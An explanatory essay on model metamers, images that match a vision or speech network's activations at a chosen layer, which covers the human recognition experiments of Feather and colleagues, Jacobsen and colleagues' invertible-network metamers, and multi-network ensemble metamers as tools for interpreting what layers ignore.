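Suppose a layer keeps only the sum of two pixels. A photograph with the pixel values (1, 3) and an image with the values (4, 0) both give 4, so every later layer receives the same input for both. Real layers lose information in similar ways when they merge neighbouring positions or replace negative results with zero, which turns both −1 and −5 into 0. An ImageNet network computes 1,000 class scores from about 150,000 colour values, so many images must have nearly the same scores.

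The example also suggests why a metamer can look like noise. If the optimization starts from noise with pixel values (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 and has to rise to 4. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises each by 1, giving (2.5, 1.5). The first pixel is still brighter by 1, although it was darker in the photograph, because the loss depends only on the sum. Real networks are more complicated, but noise that doesn't affect the matched layer should remain in their metamers too.

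Most images that share an activation vector need not resemble photographs. Suppose that pixels take whole values from 0 to 4, that neighbouring pixels in photographs never differ by more than 2, and that each activation is the sum of two neighbouring pixels. Five pairs of values add up to 4, and three of them follow the rule for photographs. In an image made of 100 pairs that each add up to 4, fewer than one in 10²² of the metamers follow the rule in every pair.

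A late layer can contain enough information to choose among photographs but not enough to rule out static. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from activations. It recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers and even from the class probabilities. A network trained on photographs can do this by learning which of the possible images are typical. Given a sum of 4, it could output (2, 2) and usually be nearly right.

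### Testing metamers on people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people can recognize metamers. They used five standard ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-50, five networks trained on larger collections, and four trained without labels. They generated the metamers without the penalties that make pictures look natural, to see what the networks themselves ignore.

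The optimization ran for 24,000 steps per image. It never reaches a perfect match, so Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if it passed two tests. First, the network had to assign it to the same one of 16 broad categories as the photograph. Its activations also had to match the photograph's better than chance on the Spearman correlation, the Pearson correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio. With x for the photograph's activations and y for the metamer's,

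SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σx² / Σ(x − y)²)

Unlike the correlations, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) depends on how strong the activations are. An image that produces the photograph's activation pattern at ten times the strength has an SNR of −19 decibels. For comparison, the SNR is +20 decibels when the error is one tenth as long as the photograph's activation vector.

They computed the same three measures for a million random pairs of training images to estimate what chance would produce, and a metamer had to fall outside that range on all three. In ImageNet, about a thousand of those pairs would show the same class by chance, so this standard is much stricter than the same-class baseline that Geirhos and colleagues used. Typical metamers had correlations close to 1 at the matched layer.

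The test with people used 400 photographs, 25 from each of the 16 categories.

1. Show a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 300.
2. Show 16 icons, such as a bear, a chair and a truck.
3. Ask the participant to click on the category of the image.

Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognize a metamer by remembering its original. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

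People recognized the unaltered photographs in at least roughly 89 percent of trials. For most networks, metamers from the early layers were fully recognizable, mainly because they still looked like the original photographs. People's accuracy declined from layer to layer, ending near the 6 percent expected from guessing. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs, which the procedure more or less guarantees.

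Several simple explanations for why people couldn't recognize the metamers failed. Small differences in how closely the activations matched did not predict which metamers people could recognize. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results. In two speech-recognition networks, metamers of spoken words generated from late layers sounded like noise.

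Feather and colleagues also showed the metamers to other networks, which generally couldn't recognize the ResNet-50's metamers from its late layers either. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that people recognized well were also the ones that other networks recognized well. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than required by the task. People might have peculiar metamers too, but nobody can test this without reading out all the activations of a brain, which isn't possible. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to the networks made their metamers much less peculiar, so a recognition system needn't have this property.

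### What makes metamers more recognizable

One of those changes was adversarial training, in which a network also learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. People recognized metamers from each of the five adversarially trained vision networks significantly better than those from the standard network. Training with random changes of the same size did not improve recognition in this way. But the late metamers were still harder to recognize than photographs, and because people chose from only 16 categories, they could have guessed the category of even a badly distorted image.

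Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties made the metamers of a standard AlexNet easier to recognize, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained AlexNet. The activations also tended to match less well. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers for AlexNet's first stage passed the acceptance tests.

Resistance to adversarial examples doesn't seem to explain how well people recognize a network's metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the two were not significantly correlated. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally resistant. One smooths its feature maps before shrinking them, and the other begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. The version with smoothing had much more recognizable metamers, though mainly in the intermediate layers.

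Adversarial training may even make a network ignore more of what matters in an image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes are more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's true class but not the network's answer. A network trained to give the same answer after any small change will also do so when the change matters, for example when a short stroke turns one handwritten digit into another. This is compatible with the finding of Feather and colleagues, who started from noise rather than making small changes to real images.

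### Metamers that look like something else

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made metamers that look like pictures of the wrong thing rather than like noise.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It outputs as many numbers as the image has colour values. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the predicted class. To make a metamer, they combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse.

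In the two-pixel example, let the score be the sum of the pixels and the ignored number be the first pixel minus the second. One photograph is (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. Another is (5, 1), with a sum of 6 and a difference of 4. Combining the first photograph's sum with the second's difference gives the image (4, 0), which has the same score as the first photograph.

Each ImageNet metamer looked like the image that supplied the numbers the classifier ignored, but all 1,000 of its class probabilities exactly matched those of the other image. The classifier was about as accurate as a VGG19, with an error rate of 29.5 percent compared with 28.7 percent, and somewhat less accurate than a ResNet-50, at 24.7 percent. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, although there they had to use optimization and matched the scores only approximately.

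The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing the hidden activations as unchanged. In an invertible network, two different images can never have the same activations throughout a hidden layer. The images share only the 1,000 outputs, so the result is evidence only about the very end of the network.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the picture that bears on it. They tested this by adding to each image of a handwritten digit a single pixel whose position gave away the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them. When they removed the pixel, the ResNet got 73.8 percent wrong and the reversible network 57.1 percent, although the digits were still clearly visible. They then changed the reversible network's training so that a second classifier could not read the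 digit from the ignored numbers. Its error fell to 34.7 percent, so the problem remained even on these small, simple images.

### What a match at one layer leaves open

In a network that computes each layer from the previous one, a match carries forward but not back. If two images have the same activations at one layer, they have the same activations at every later layer. Earlier layers may differ, and Feather and colleagues found that in general they did. (Some networks, such as ResNets, also pass values around a block of layers. In these, the researchers matched only points where all the routes had come together.)

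A metamer made at a late layer can thus show the same pattern as the optimized visualizations in Inception-V1, with low similarity early in the network and high similarity near the end. Comparing sets of images at one late layer wouldn't reveal the difference in earlier layers. If someone made a perfect metamer of every photograph in a reference set, at the layer that the FID uses, the two sets would have identical means and covariances there. The FID would be 0, as would the maximum mean discrepancy with any kernel, but people might still see only static in the metamers. Natural activations at one layer are therefore no evidence that a person will interpret the image correctly. With the metamers by Jacobsen and colleagues, a person may confidently see the wrong object.

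### Faithful and readable images

An unrecognizable metamer is still faithful to the network, in the sense that everything after the matched layer responds to it as it does to the photograph. But it isn't readable, because a person looking at it can't tell what the network responds to. The realistic cow on grass, made for a unit that responds only to grass, is readable but misleading.

Feather and colleagues argue that penalizing unnatural-looking images hides how far a network's responses depart from human perception. For a researcher studying what a network ignores, an image that looks like static may be the correct result.

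A metamer can accurately show what a layer ignores without explaining how the network processes photographs, because the ignored differences may rarely occur among photographs. In the two-pixel example, a layer that keeps only the sum loses almost nothing if neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal. Feather and colleagues note that networks with unrecognizable metamers often agree with people about natural images and sounds. Discarding information is also not necessarily a fault. *MAME* (2025), a paper on finding metamers using human feedback, cites brain-scan evidence that object-selective areas of the visual system represent something like texture, in the form of Gram matrices.

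Several metamers of the same photograph can be easier to interpret than one. For example, if a layer responds identically to (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), we can infer that it keeps the sum. Similarly, Mahendran and Vedaldi's flamingos vary in number and position, which suggests that the last layers retain little about where the bird is. The comparison only helps if people can see what the metamers have in common, so they would probably learn nothing from a set of noise-like patterns, even if these matched the layer's activations just as well.

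### Matching several layers or several networks

Matching several layers exactly is equivalent to matching only the earliest of them, because its activations determine all the later ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi's results show that inverting an early layer nearly returns the original photograph. If the matched layers included an early one, people would therefore recognize the image and its activations would be natural throughout the network, but it would explain no more than the photograph does.

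In practice, matches are approximate, and a small error in an early layer can grow as it passes through the network, as happens with adversarial examples. Including the later layers in the loss would correct this. Another option is a looser match. VITAL matches the distribution of values in several layers and ignores their positions, so the image is no longer a copy of any photograph, but its activations aren't guaranteed to be natural.

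No published experiment seems to have matched several layers of one network in full and tested the images on people, although one may have been described as image reconstruction. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies metamers to networks that process graphs instead of pictures. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched one layer in each of several networks.

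The researchers expected that an image matched in several networks would depend less on what any one network is insensitive to. They ran the optimization for 40,000 steps in total, switching to the next network every ten steps. One group consisted of four convolutional networks: a ConvNeXt, an AlexNet and two ResNets. The researchers matched layers at 20, 50 or 80 percent of each network's depth and ran the resulting images through about 25 other networks.

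Metamers made with the four convolutional networks remained recognizable even at 80 percent depth. Accuracy for late metamers averaged 42 percent across the networks that judged them, compared with less than 20 percent in most earlier experiments. The paper does not make clear which groups of networks this average covers. Feather and colleagues also tested metamers from the final layer, which is a harder test than 80 percent depth.

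Groups of standard vision transformers did not produce recognizable metamers from late layers. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked very natural, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues did not test people, so their remarks on what humans would recognize are their own impressions.

This remedy also has a drawback when the goal is to explain a single network. If an image is matched in four networks and one of them relies on an odd texture that the other three ignore, the image must still contain that texture, but the other three also constrain the rest of the picture. The added detail makes the image easier to recognize, but a viewer can't tell which details the network under study would have required on its own.
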